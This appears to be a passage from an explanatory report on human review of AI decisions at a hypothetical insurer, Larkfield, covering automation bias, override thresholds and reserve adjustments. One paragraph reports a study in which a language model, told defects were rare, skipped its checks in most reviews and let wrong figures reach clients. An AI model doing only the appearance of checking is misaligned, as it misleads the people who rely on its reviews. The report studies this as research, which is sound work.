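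An independent judgment has perhaps the best support of all the remedies, though the evidence does not come from insurance. If it adds ten minutes, it costs Larkfield $10 a claim. If one denial in ten is wrong and each wrong denial costs $2,000, every percentage point added to the catch rate is worth $2 per denial, so the step pays for itself if it raises the catch rate by more than five points. Routine payments do not need the step, since on Larkfield's figures they are not worth reviewing at all.

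Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer also leaves useful evidence. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that it is unclear how anyone could prove that an AI system did not influence a human decision. A time-stamped first judgment would help a lot, particularly in states such as Arizona that require a health insurer's doctor to use independent judgment. Larkfield's software would have to hide the tool's answer until the handler had saved a figure, because a handler in a hurry could otherwise copy it.

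### Explanations, confidence figures and warnings

The evidence that explanations reduce automation bias is mixed, although vendors often present them as the solution. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

Results are better on some tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. With explanations written by a language model, people accepted 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, leaving more than half of its errors uncorrected. That works out at about 73% correct overall. No other form of support tested raised their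 accuracy above the AI's own 60%.

One likely reason the results conflict is that explanations help when checking an answer is much easier than working it out, as *Trusting the Tool* reports. If Larkfield's system explains a refusal with "the policy ended on 3 March, see page 2", a handler can check that in seconds. If the explanation is "the damage is inconsistent with a low-speed collision", the handler would need an engineer to check it, and the confident wording may discourage them from asking for one. Larkfield should ask for explanations that cite a document and treat any others as claims that still need evidence.

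Confidence figures have a similar limitation. In a 2020 experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that showing people the AI's confidence helped them judge when to trust it but did not make their final decisions more accurate. A handler who is unsure about a claim gains little from learning that the system is unsure too. Larkfield can get more value from a tested confidence figure by using it to choose which claims go to an experienced handler, instead of showing it on the screen.

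Simple warnings help reviewers somewhat. Vicente and Matute ran three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with advice from a biased AI. In the first, with 175 university students, those who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its errors than those who read that it was right 80% of the time. In the second, a general warning about errors and bias also helped. In the third, people with both the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who had no AI. Earlier studies disagree about whether it matters if a warning gives the error rate or the accuracy rate, so Larkfield should not rely on changing the on-screen wording.

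Reviewers' beliefs about the error rate could matter more than the wording. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which a language model reviewed drafts, 30% of which were defective. When told the true rate, the model looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When told the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The result may not carry over to people. Still, it would be unwise to give handlers a vendor's figure of "97% accuracy" before anyone has tested it on Larkfield's claims.

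### Practice, time and a second reader

Seeing a few errors does little by itself to teach reviewers to catch others. In the emissions study, participants who began with three wrong figures handled the rest no differently from those who began with three correct ones. Training probably has to show people which errors they missed and why. "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong," Rigissa Megalokonomou, who helped run the study of teachers, told Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The team is developing a training course but has not yet reported whether it works.

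Larkfield could build its own practice set from 40 old claims, ten of them with errors that the validator found in testing. Most of the ten should involve misapplied rules, since people find those hardest to catch. Handlers would see the right answer after each claim, and Larkfield could compare their catch rates on fresh claims before and after the course. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), mentions a related idea, reliance drills, in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff rely too heavily on AI. Larkfield could keep testing this after the course by mixing known-answer cases into reviewers' everyday work.

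Giving reviewers more time has less experimental support than one might expect. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between the time people took and their accuracy. After adjusting for other differences between participants, they found that slower people caught more errors but also changed more correct figures. The study did not test the effect of reducing a heavy caseload, so it does not show what would happen if Larkfield halved its handlers' targets. It does suggest that someone who lacks the knowledge to spot an error will not find it by looking for longer.

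Reviewers still need a minimum amount of time for each file. Larkfield's $25 review pays for 25 minutes of a handler's time at $60 an hour, so reviewing 2,000 denials a month takes about 833 hours, or six handlers who each spend 140 hours a month on reviews. If Larkfield assigns only three, they will have about 12.5 minutes for each file. If reading the policy, the photographs and the customer's statement takes 15 minutes, even well-trained handlers will have to skip something.

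Adding a second reader helps less than one might expect, because people tend to miss the same errors. If two handlers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. Suppose instead that half the errors are easy, with a catch rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a catch rate of 30%. Each handler still catches 60% overall, but together they catch 99% of the easy errors and 51% of the hard ones, or 75% overall. They will catch fewer still if the second handler can see what the first decided. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people who have seen the same AI suggestion can make their work look better than it is.

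On Larkfield's figures, a second review of every denial would cost more than it saves. It would raise the catch rate by 15 points, saving $30 per denial, but the second reader would cost $25 and would also overturn some correct denials, at a cost of about $21. With the other figures unchanged, the second review would save money only if a wrongful denial cost more than about $3,100. Larkfield could use second readers only for large claims and choose people whose knowledge differs from the first reviewer's. A handler and a vehicle engineer will miss fewer of the same errors than two handlers who trained together.

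### What a qualified reviewer needs

In laws that call for a "qualified" or "competent" reviewer, those words usually refer to a licence or professional background. The experiments suggest that how the job is set up matters as much as who does it. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own actions (an exhausted reviewer has little), and the motivation to do the job properly. For a claims department, these translate into five requirements that an auditor could check.

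| Requirement | What Larkfield would provide | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Reviewers who pass a test on misapplied rules | They correct typing errors but rarely a wrong reading of the policy |
| The full file | Photographs, policy, statements and call notes on one screen | The log shows decisions on files that nobody opened |
| Time | A caseload based on how long the documents take to read | Review times fall whenever the queue grows |
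| Authority | Power to change the result, or a same-day answer from someone who can | Reviewers correct overpayments far more often than underpayments |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Targets that do not depend on matching the system | Overrides stop near the end of the month |

Reviewers need to know about the particular kind of decision they are checking. A handler with 20 years' experience of car repairs may know little about injury claims. Inexperienced staff need special care, because AI can both help and harm their decisions the most. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. Larkfield might let new handlers use the tool on small payments and have senior staff review denials.

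A reviewer who has the full file may know something the system does not. Without it, even an expert is mostly guessing whether to trust the system. Cigna's reviewers had medical licences, but they could not know what was in a patient's notes without reading them.

Penalties for disagreeing are often less obvious than the 1% target that naviHealth reportedly set. Suppose Larkfield expects handlers to close 20 claims in a seven-hour day, or one every 21 minutes. If an override takes half an hour of extra paperwork, each one puts the handler more than a claim behind. The daily target then discourages overrides, even if no manager has told handlers to agree with the system. Larkfield could count an override as two claims or leave reviews out of the target. But it should not reward each override, since that would encourage handlers to change correct decisions.

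Reviewers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. The bankers and recruiters in the European study said they could not judge the AI's performance or their own without this feedback, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Larkfield could send each handler a monthly list of their overrides, each with the final repair bill or appeal result.

Finally, people who only review may lose the skill that qualifies them to review. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided after three months of working with AI. If handlers decided one claim in ten without the tool, they would stay in practice. Larkfield would also learn how accurate they are on their own, which it needs to know to tell whether the system or the reviewer is weaker.

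## When to override a single decision

Even with the full file and the authority to change a decision, reviewers who override whenever they would have decided differently will replace many correct answers, because even experts make mistakes and disagree. The claims experts who checked the invented files in *InsClaimBench* differed from the reference answer on about 6% of individual rules. The override rule in the table therefore depends on what the reviewer can point to in the file.

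| What the reviewer finds | Example in claims | Example in credit | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relevant fact that the system lacked or misread | The system read a $4,200 repair bill as $420 | The missed payments belong to someone with the same name | Override |
| A case outside the system's tested scope | A motorcycle, when the validator tested only cars | A business loan, when the validator tested only personal loans | Ignore the answer and decide from the documents |
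| An answer that contradicts the policy or the law | The system refuses hail damage that the policy covers | The system marks down income from public assistance, which US law forbids | Override |
| A stated reason that is false | "The policy ended on 3 March", but the customer had renewed it | "No regular income", but bank statements show a monthly salary | Override, unless the documents support the answer for another reason |
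| Unease that the reviewer cannot explain | Something about the customer's account seems odd | The business plan seems too good | Escalate |

If none of these applies, the reviewer should let the answer stand. A fact is relevant only if it could change the answer, so a misspelt street name would not usually count. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) similarly argues that judges should be able to override an algorithm when data errors or unusual facts make it unreliable.

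### The broken leg

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a justified override. Suppose a formula predicts a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor's doctor says the professor has just broken a leg. A sensible person would override the prediction, even if the formula is excellent, because broken legs are too rare in the data for the formula to include them.

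The broken leg is a good reason to override because anyone can check it and its effect on the prediction is obvious, but few facts are this clear. Meehl spent much of his career arguing that simple formulas usually predict at least as well as experts. In 1989 he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, and so make more wrong corrections than right ones.

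Suppose Larkfield's system refuses a theft claim because the customer reported it nine days late, but a hospital letter in the file shows that the customer was in intensive care for eight of those days. The letter is a "broken leg", a rare and decisive fact that the system didn't account for, so it justifies overriding the refusal. A handler's impression that the customer sounded honest on the phone would not justify an override.

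### How sure the reviewer has to be

Many facts make an error more likely without proving it. For these, Larkfield can set an override threshold using its earlier cost figures of $2,000 for a wrongful denial and $500 for a wrongful payment. If *p* is the chance that a denial is wrong, leaving it in place costs *p* × $2,000 on average, and paying the claim costs (1 − *p*) × $500. The two are equal when *p* is 500 ÷ 2,500, or 20%, so the handler should pay the claim when *p* is above 20%.

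The system's denials are wrong 10% of the time, so a handler who knows nothing else should leave them alone. To find out which warning signs matter, the validator could have experts decide 300 denials again. Suppose they find that 30 were wrong and 270 were right:

| Warning sign | Wrong denials with the sign | Correct denials with the sign | Chance that a denial with the sign is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
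| The crash date differs from the one in the police report | 10 of 30 | 9 of 270 | 10 of 19, or 53% |
| The photographs are blurred | 10 of 30 | 60 of 270 | 10 of 70, or 14% |

Conflicting dates are ten times as common in wrong denials as in correct ones. They raise the chance that a denial is wrong to 53%, so the handler should override it. Blurred photographs are only 1.5 times as common in wrong denials and raise the chance to 14%, which is too low for an override. But with only 70 such files, the true figure could be from about 8% to 24%, so the handler should escalate the decision.

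Escalation also makes sense on cost. Suppose a specialist's opinion costs $200, including the delay, and specialists catch 80% of wrong denials without overturning any correct ones. The average cost of each choice would be:

| Chance that the denial is wrong | Leave it | Pay the claim | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200 | $450 | $240 |
| 14% | $286 | $429 | $257 |
| 53% | $1,053 | $237 | $411 |

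On these figures, escalation is the cheapest choice between about 13% and 33%. The 20% threshold applies when a handler has no specialist to ask. The validator could give handlers a short list of signs that justify an override and another of signs that justify escalation, so that they don't have to do this arithmetic for each claim.

Handlers need far stronger evidence to refuse a payment that the system recommends than to overturn a denial. Refusal is justified only if the probability that the payment is wrong exceeds 2,000 ÷ 2,500, or 80%, and only 2% of recommended payments are wrong. A warning sign must therefore be almost 200 times as common in wrong payments as in correct ones, compared with 2.25 times for overturning a denial. In practice, the handler needs something close to proof, such as a policy that ended before the crash.

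A handler who combines signs risks counting the same problem twice. Two unrelated signs that are each 1.5 times as common in wrong denials would together bring the chance of error to 20%. But if the photographs are blurred and the number plate is unreadable, both signs probably reflect the same problem, and the handler should count them as one.

The same method works for credit, though the threshold can be very different. Suppose a lender loses $600 in profit when it refuses someone who would have repaid, and $5,400 when a borrower defaults. A loan officer should overturn a refusal only if the applicant's chance of repaying is above 5,400 ÷ 6,000, or 90%. If that chance is 80%, the refusal should stand. If the officer then discovers that a default on the applicant's record belongs to someone else, and correcting the error raises the chance to 95%, the officer should lend.

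These figures include only the lender's losses. If a wrongful refusal also costs the applicant $1,200 and the lender counts that loss, the threshold falls to 75%, and the applicant with an 80% chance qualifies without any correction.

### What lenders gained from overriding

The field studies closest to claims work come from lending, where researchers can see how decisions turned out. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 companies that sell goods on credit and use the same outside model to set customers' credit limits. Half, chosen at random, received a slider to adjust the model's suggested limit using their own knowledge. Later payments and credit scores improved more among customers of the companies with the slider than among customers of the other companies.

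The improvement in credit risk came from private firms with no public accounts or social media pages. The model had little information on these firms, but the lenders may have known them from past dealings. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms that used social media. The trial covered only a few months, so it does not show whether the benefit lasted.

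When lenders were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but won more orders, which they may have considered worthwhile. A Larkfield manager might similarly pay a doubtful claim to keep a large fleet customer. The manager should record that as a commercial decision, not as a correction of the system.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers at a Chinese small-business lender approved in 2024. An AI system recommended the amount, interest rate and term of each loan. An officer then interviewed the borrower for about half an hour and made the decision. The loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan each, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms, but the officers made about 43% of the loans less profitable.

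Officers added more value when their notes contained information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why the business had been in a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the borrower's home town, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working at peak hours or around national holidays. They also added less when they asked borrowers for figures that the AI had already processed.

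The average gain is weaker evidence for human judgment than it looks. The officers lent about 27% more per loan than the AI recommended, and larger loans earn more if borrowers repay them. Chen and colleagues also had to assume that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms. The differences between officers' good and bad overrides are more useful to Larkfield, because they show what kind of information to look for.

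A false or contradictory reason also seems to be a good cue to override a decision. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment that varied how much information loan evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected a specific mistake.

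Evaluators who could see the algorithm's reasons chose better cases in which to disagree with it, though they did not disagree much more often. The evaluators were most useful when the reasons seemed to contradict each other. As a result, the lender wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Too much disagreement made the decisions worse. In another experiment at a microloan company, Lu and Zhang found in *1 + 1 > 2?* that evaluators' decisions improved significantly when they had plenty of information and the machine's explanations.

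At Larkfield, a claim might be denied because of "a low-speed collision" even though the repair estimate lists two inflated airbags. A handler who could see only the word "refuse" would miss this contradiction.

A complicated file justifies an override only if it is also outside what the validator tested or has one of the other problems in the table. *Rise of the Machines* describes a randomised experiment in car lending in which an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriters, with 6.8% lower default rates. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but on riskier and more complex ones the humans' results got much worse while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable.

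### Why most bail judges did worse and child-protection staff did better

The strongest evidence against overriding algorithms freely comes from a study of bail judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant before trial. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

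A lenient judge releases more people who then miss a court date or commit another offence, but may still be good at predicting who will. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe how a detained person would have behaved if released, so the researchers estimated this from the results of judges who had released nearly all similar defendants. The comparison was fair because the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random.

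The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done no worse by choosing at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The successful judges had about as much experience as the weaker judges, overrode the algorithm about as often and did so for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a violent offence while on release. A claims handler who has just uncovered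 a fraud may likewise be more inclined to suspect fraud in the next file.

Experience is therefore a poor guide to who should be free to override. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, distinguish between facts that only the judge can see and noise, such as the judge's tiredness or a defendant's manner. They conclude that there is still little evidence on when judges' overrides help. Overrides can be unfair as well as inaccurate. In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023).

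Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, with help from a tool that scores each report's risk from 1 to 20. A software fault made the tool treat some past records as zero, so some scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out the correct scores and compared them with what the staff did.

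Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low were then accepted for services, compared with 15% of the other families in that range, so staff were probably responding to real needs. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. Scores there could trigger a flag, which required staff to get a supervisor's approval if they decided not to investigate. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake.

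The staff could hear the allegation, open the original records and draw on their training from before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions helped, but could not test each one separately. Many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study provides less evidence about large errors.

The two results are compatible because the tasks were different. The child-protection staff noticed when a score did not fit the records, while most of the judges tried to predict behaviour better than a normally working algorithm. People seem much better at the first task. This supports an override rule that starts with facts the system lacked or misread, though neither study involved insurance.

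Unease that no specific fact supports is closer to what the weaker judges relied on. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people overseeing an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. A handler's comfort with an answer is therefore also weak evidence that the answer is right.

Larkfield should not ignore unease completely, because an experienced handler may notice a real problem before being able to name it. Escalating the file lets someone else look for a fact that explains the unease. That person should see the file before hearing what the handler suspects. If they find nothing, the system's answer should stand.

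### When the law requires a fresh decision

Under Larkfield's threshold, a handler who finds nothing wrong with a denial leaves it in place, partly because nine in ten of the system's denials are correct. A health insurer's doctor cannot reason this way in Arizona or Utah. The law there requires independent medical judgment, and a doctor who agrees with the system because it is usually right is relying on the system.

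Where such a law applies, the doctor has to decide afresh, starting from the patient's records, and should refuse care only if those records would justify the refusal without the system. This is also the safest approach under laws such as California's, which reserve the decision for a qualified professional. The doctor should not use the 20% threshold or the list of warning signs to make that decision.

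This could make decisions less accurate, because a doctor working alone may make more mistakes than the system. Legislators can still reasonably want a decision from someone who can examine the patient's circumstances and answer for the result, since the system's error rate is an average and may not hold for an unusual patient. Someone who shares Meehl's view of formulas might think these benefits don't justify the loss of accuracy.

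The doctor should not see the recommendation before deciding. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who followed a recommendation might expect less blame if the decision turned out badly.

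The insurer can still use the system as a safeguard against wrongful denials after the doctor has saved a decision. If the doctor refuses care that the system would have approved, a second doctor could decide the case independently. An approval should stand even if the system would have refused the care, so that the system can never cause a wrongful denial.

### What to write down

An override record should let someone who was not there understand what the reviewer changed and check the reason. Larkfield's might look like this:

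| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Case and system version | Claim 20418, model 6.2, prompt 14 |
| System's answer and stated reason | Refuse, because "the policy ended on 3 March" |
| Reviewer's first answer, if saved before seeing the system's | Pay $3,900, saved at 10:42 |
| Final decision | Pay $3,900, at 10:47 |
| Ground for the override | The stated reason is false |
| Evidence and where to find it | Renewal letter, page 2 |
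| Whether the system had this fact | Yes, but it used the old policy |
| Documents opened | Policy, renewal letter, photographs, customer's statement |
| Who decided, and with what authority | J. Ortiz, who can approve up to $5,000 |
| Anyone consulted, and their answer | Nobody |
| Later result | Repair bill of $3,940 |

"Professional judgment" is not a sufficient reason for an override, because nobody can check it. The most important entry in the override record is the evidence for the reviewer's decision. The reviewer should complete this entry before the result is known, since it is easy to invent a good reason afterwards. If someone corrects the record later, the software should keep the original entry.

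The software can fill in most of the other lines to keep the paperwork short. Confirming a denial should require a similar note of the evidence, so that agreeing with the system is no easier than overriding it.

Good notes can also show which overrides are worth making. The Chinese lender required its officers to record their reasons and what they learned in the interview. Chen and colleagues used those notes to identify which information helped.

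Larkfield also needs to record the warning signs in denials that handlers don't override. If handlers noted blurred photographs only when they overrode a denial, the validator would not know about the 60 correct denials with the same problem, which would make the sign look far more serious than it is. For escalated cases, the record should state what the specialist found. If several uneasy handlers noticed the same thing, the validator can test it and add it to the list.

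## When to adjust a price or a reserve

Adjusting a price or a reserve affects far more people or money than overriding one claim. If Larkfield insures 200,000 cars at an average of $300 and cuts its prices by 1%, it gives up $600,000 a year. Every dollar it takes off the reserve adds a dollar to profit before tax. Handlers can often spot a wrong override from the repair bill within weeks, but Larkfield may not know for years whether a price or reserve adjustment was right, because some injury claims stay open that long.

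As with a single claim, the best reason to depart from the system's answer is a relevant fact the system didn't have. But for a price or a reserve, that fact usually concerns the whole business, such as a change in how quickly the company pays claims, so nobody can check it by opening one file.

### A reserve that rises by $4.5 million

Actuaries often estimate reserves with the chain-ladder method, which assumes that payments on recent accidents will grow as payments on earlier ones did. They set out the payments in a reserving triangle, which tracks how the claims from each year develop, as the Bank of England's *From magnifying glass to drone* explains. Suppose Larkfield has grown, and its triangle at the end of 2026 looks like this, in millions of dollars:

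| Year of the accidents | Paid by end of year 1 | By end of year 2 | By end of year 3 | By end of year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 | 32 | 40 | 50 |
| 2024 | 20 | 32 | 40 | |
| 2025 | 20 | 32 | | |
| 2026 | 23 | | | |

Total payments grew by a factor of 1.6 in the second year (32 ÷ 20), then by 1.25 in both the third and fourth years. If nothing is left to pay after that, the full growth factor is 1.6 × 1.25 × 1.25, or 2.5. In a normal year, $20 million × 2.5 gives a final cost of $50 million, and the reserve is the $30 million not yet paid. For 2026, $23 million × 2.5 gives $57.5 million, so the reserve rises to $34.5 million.

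But suppose Larkfield began using an AI tool in January 2026 that pays simple claims sooner. If the tool changed only the timing of payments, the final cost is still $50 million, so the reserve should be $27 million and the growth factor should be 50 ÷ 23, or about 2.17. The chain-ladder factor of 2.5 would be too high because it reflects how Larkfield paid claims before it adopted the tool.

This problem could become common. AI has cut some insurers' processing times for low-severity claims by 80%, according to a report from the claims company Sedgwick cited in Insurance Journal (2026). But the American Academy of Actuaries (2026) warns that an AI system that sorts claims wrongly can delay payouts or overload senior adjusters. If Larkfield paid only $18 million in the first year because of such delays, the method would estimate the final cost at $45 million, which is $5 million too low.

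A machine-learning model trained on Larkfield's old payments could make the same mistake, and the mistake would be harder to find because the model might have no single growth factor for an actuary to question.

### Faster payment or larger losses?

The most useful check is to count closed claims. The study notes *Berquist-Sherman Techniques* explain that actuaries calculate the disposal rate by dividing the number of claims closed so far by the total number they eventually expect. Suppose Larkfield expects 10,000 claims from each year's accidents and pays each claim when it closes.

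| At the end of the first year | Earlier years | 2026, if the tool only pays sooner | 2026, if claims cost more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims closed | 5,000 | 5,750 | 5,000 |
| Disposal rate | 50% | 57.5% | 50% |
| Average payment | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,600 |
| Total paid | $20 million | $23 million | $23 million |

Real results will rarely be this clear, partly because a tool for simple claims speeds up the cheapest ones. If the 750 extra claims cost only $1,500 each, they account for $1.1 million of the $3 million increase. The other $1.9 million must have another cause, even though the disposal rate has risen as expected under the first explanation. Larkfield should therefore compare disposal rates and average payments separately for windscreens, bodywork and injuries.

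It can then look at the claims still open. If the tool only brought payments forward, the handlers' reserves on individual cases should have fallen by roughly the amount paid early. Those reserves can also mislead, especially if a tool now helps set them. According to a Casualty Actuarial Society handout (2007), a rise in outstanding losses caused by faster settlement can look like more cautious case reserving.

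Other possible explanations are unrelated to the tool. Larkfield may have insured more cars or riskier drivers, garages may have raised their prices, or a few very large claims may have arrived early. BattleActs, a study site for actuarial exams, also lists court decisions. A newer possibility is that customers are using their own AI agents to challenge claims decisions. Actuarial Review (2026) predicts that this will change how actuaries set prices and reserves. If more challenges succeeded, claims would become larger and their timing would change.

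If the checks suggest that claims are being paid faster, Larkfield can correct the triangle instead of subtracting $7.5 million from the estimate. In 1977 the actuaries James Berquist and Richard Sherman published a method for restating past payments as if an insurer had always settled claims at its current speed. At a disposal rate of 57.5%, Larkfield would have paid about $23 million in the first year of each earlier period too. The growth factor becomes 2.17, and the estimate returns to $50 million.

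Larkfield can compare the chain ladder estimate with one from the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method, which starts with an expected final cost, here $50 million. It adds the $23 million Larkfield has paid to the 60% of the expected cost that would normally still be unpaid, which gives $23 million + $30 million, or $53 million. According to *Ignorance of Crowds* (2022), this method reacts less than the chain ladder to random changes in the timing of claims, but it also gives less weight to real information in this year's payments. The $4.5 million gap between the two estimates is a reason to investigate the payments, but it doesn't show which estimate is right.

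### What each mistake costs

Suppose the tool only pays claims sooner, but Larkfield leaves the estimate at $57.5 million. Its reserve is then $7.5 million too high, its profit looks $7.5 million too low, and it can't use that money elsewhere. If the pricing team also relies on the estimate, it may raise prices by 15% to cover losses that do not exist, in which case some customers will leave and the rest will overpay.

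Suppose claims really have become more expensive, but Larkfield decides that the tool explains everything and cuts the estimate to $50 million. The reserve is then $7.5 million too low. This does not change what Larkfield owes on the 2026 accidents, but it hides the loss, and the company might pay dividends from profit it never made. If Larkfield also keeps setting prices as though a year's claims cost $50 million, it loses another $7.5 million each year until someone notices. Two years would cost $15 million, on top of the hidden $7.5 million.

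Unlike the decision to pay or refuse a claim, a reserve can fall between two estimates. An actuary who thinks there is a 70% chance that the final cost is $50 million and a 30% chance that it is $57.5 million could set the reserve at the weighted average, $52.25 million. This is reasonable if evidence supports the 70%, but less so if the actuary chose 70% because everyone in the meeting could accept $52.25 million.

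### Prices that staff may not change one by one

In most US states, a car insurer has to file its rates with the regulator and charge what it filed. If a Larkfield employee thinks $360 is too much for a careful young driver, the employee can't charge $320 instead. The employee can correct a wrong fact, such as a car listed as a delivery van, and recalculate the price with the filed formula. Changing the factor for young drivers requires a new filing and affects every young driver.

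Underwriters often have more discretion over price in business insurance. Under schedule rating, they can raise or lower a price within a filed range because of features such as a well-run warehouse. The UK does not require insurers to file rates in this way, but since 2022 its rules have barred home and car insurers from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new ones.

Filed rates also limit what an AI system may do. If a vendor's update changes the risk scores that determine premiums, Larkfield could start charging prices it never filed, even though no employee has overridden anything.

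Managers therefore make the main human judgment before the filing, when they decide how closely to follow the model. Suppose the model supports a 22% increase, from $400 to $488, for each of 20,000 customers. Larkfield limits the increase to 10%, which brings the price to $440, because a sudden jump would be hard on customers and many would leave. The limit costs $48 a customer, or $960,000 in total, in the first year. With increases limited to 10% a year, those customers would pay $484 after the second renewal and $488 after the third.

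Such a limit can be sensible, but Larkfield has to decide who pays for it. Spreading the $960,000 over its other 180,000 customers would add about $5.30 to each of their premiums. Regulators may also delay an increase. In California, the insurance commissioner must hold a hearing on a proposed rise of more than 7% in personal car insurance rates if a consumer asks for one in time. A pricing error can therefore take a long time to correct even after the insurer finds it.

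Managers may also depart from the model because it treats some groups worse than others. In its *Technical Actuarial Guidance* on models (2024), the Financial Reporting Council, which sets UK actuarial standards, describes a car insurance pricing model that is accurate overall but not for certain groups. The actuary can accept the difference, adjust the model's output, or rebuild the model with different factors. Rebuilding takes longest, but a manual adjustment can become wrong as soon as the mix of customers changes.

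### Zillow's pricing checks

Zillow's losses on houses suggest that pressure to grow can weaken human checks on prices. The company used algorithms and staff to decide what to offer for homes, which it repaired and resold. By November 2021, when it announced that it would close this business, it had written down its homes by $304 million in one quarter and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected.

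Press reports and a later shareholder lawsuit offered a different explanation: a 2021 campaign to buy homes faster and catch up with a competitor, Opendoor. According to these accounts, managers raised offers above what the normal pricing process had produced and gave pricing analysts less freedom to lower them. The accounts came from employees and from investors suing the company, so they are weaker evidence than the losses, which Zillow reported itself.

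If they are right, the algorithm was not solely to blame, because people had also overridden its prices in the direction that suited the company's targets. Zillow discovered the problem within months, when it tried to sell the houses, but an insurer that made a similar adjustment to its injury reserves might not discover it for several years.

### Which adjustments have helped

The best-known research on this kind of adjustment is about forecasts of demand for companies' products. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four British-based companies: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. Software produced each forecast, and staff could then change it. On average, the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts.

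At the three companies other than the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by only 3.6 points. Large adjustments tended to help, probably because staff made them only when they had good information and were willing to defend them. Small ones made little difference or did harm. Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones, over a third of which were in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin calculated that if staff had made only the downward adjustments, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

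That comparison may exaggerate the difference, because percentage errors penalise high forecasts more than low ones. Forecasting 150 when sales are 100 is a 50% error, while forecasting 100 when sales are 150 is a 33% error. But the number of changes in the wrong direction does not depend on this measure, and a fuller analysis by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) also found that upward changes went the wrong way more often than downward ones. They attributed this to optimism. In 2022 Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl found a similar pattern when planners at a large retailer adjusted forecasts made by AI. Large upward changes were common but often inaccurate, while large downward ones were rarer and generally better.

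None of these companies was estimating insurance reserves, so their results don't show that Larkfield should trust downward adjustments. Optimism raises a sales forecast but lowers a reserve, because a lower reserve means a higher profit. Larkfield should instead require more evidence for the changes that people want to make. Cutting its estimate from $57.5 million to $50 million may well be correct, but that cut needs more evidence because Larkfield's managers would prefer it.

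The retailer's upward adjustments seemed to double the average forecast error, from 32% to 65%, but the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage and calling the result a forecast. Insurers can cause the same confusion by adding a little caution to a reserve without saying so. If Larkfield's best estimate is $27 million and its board wants another $1 million for safety, it should record the two amounts separately, so that reviewers can later tell whether any excess came from a poor estimate or from the board's caution.

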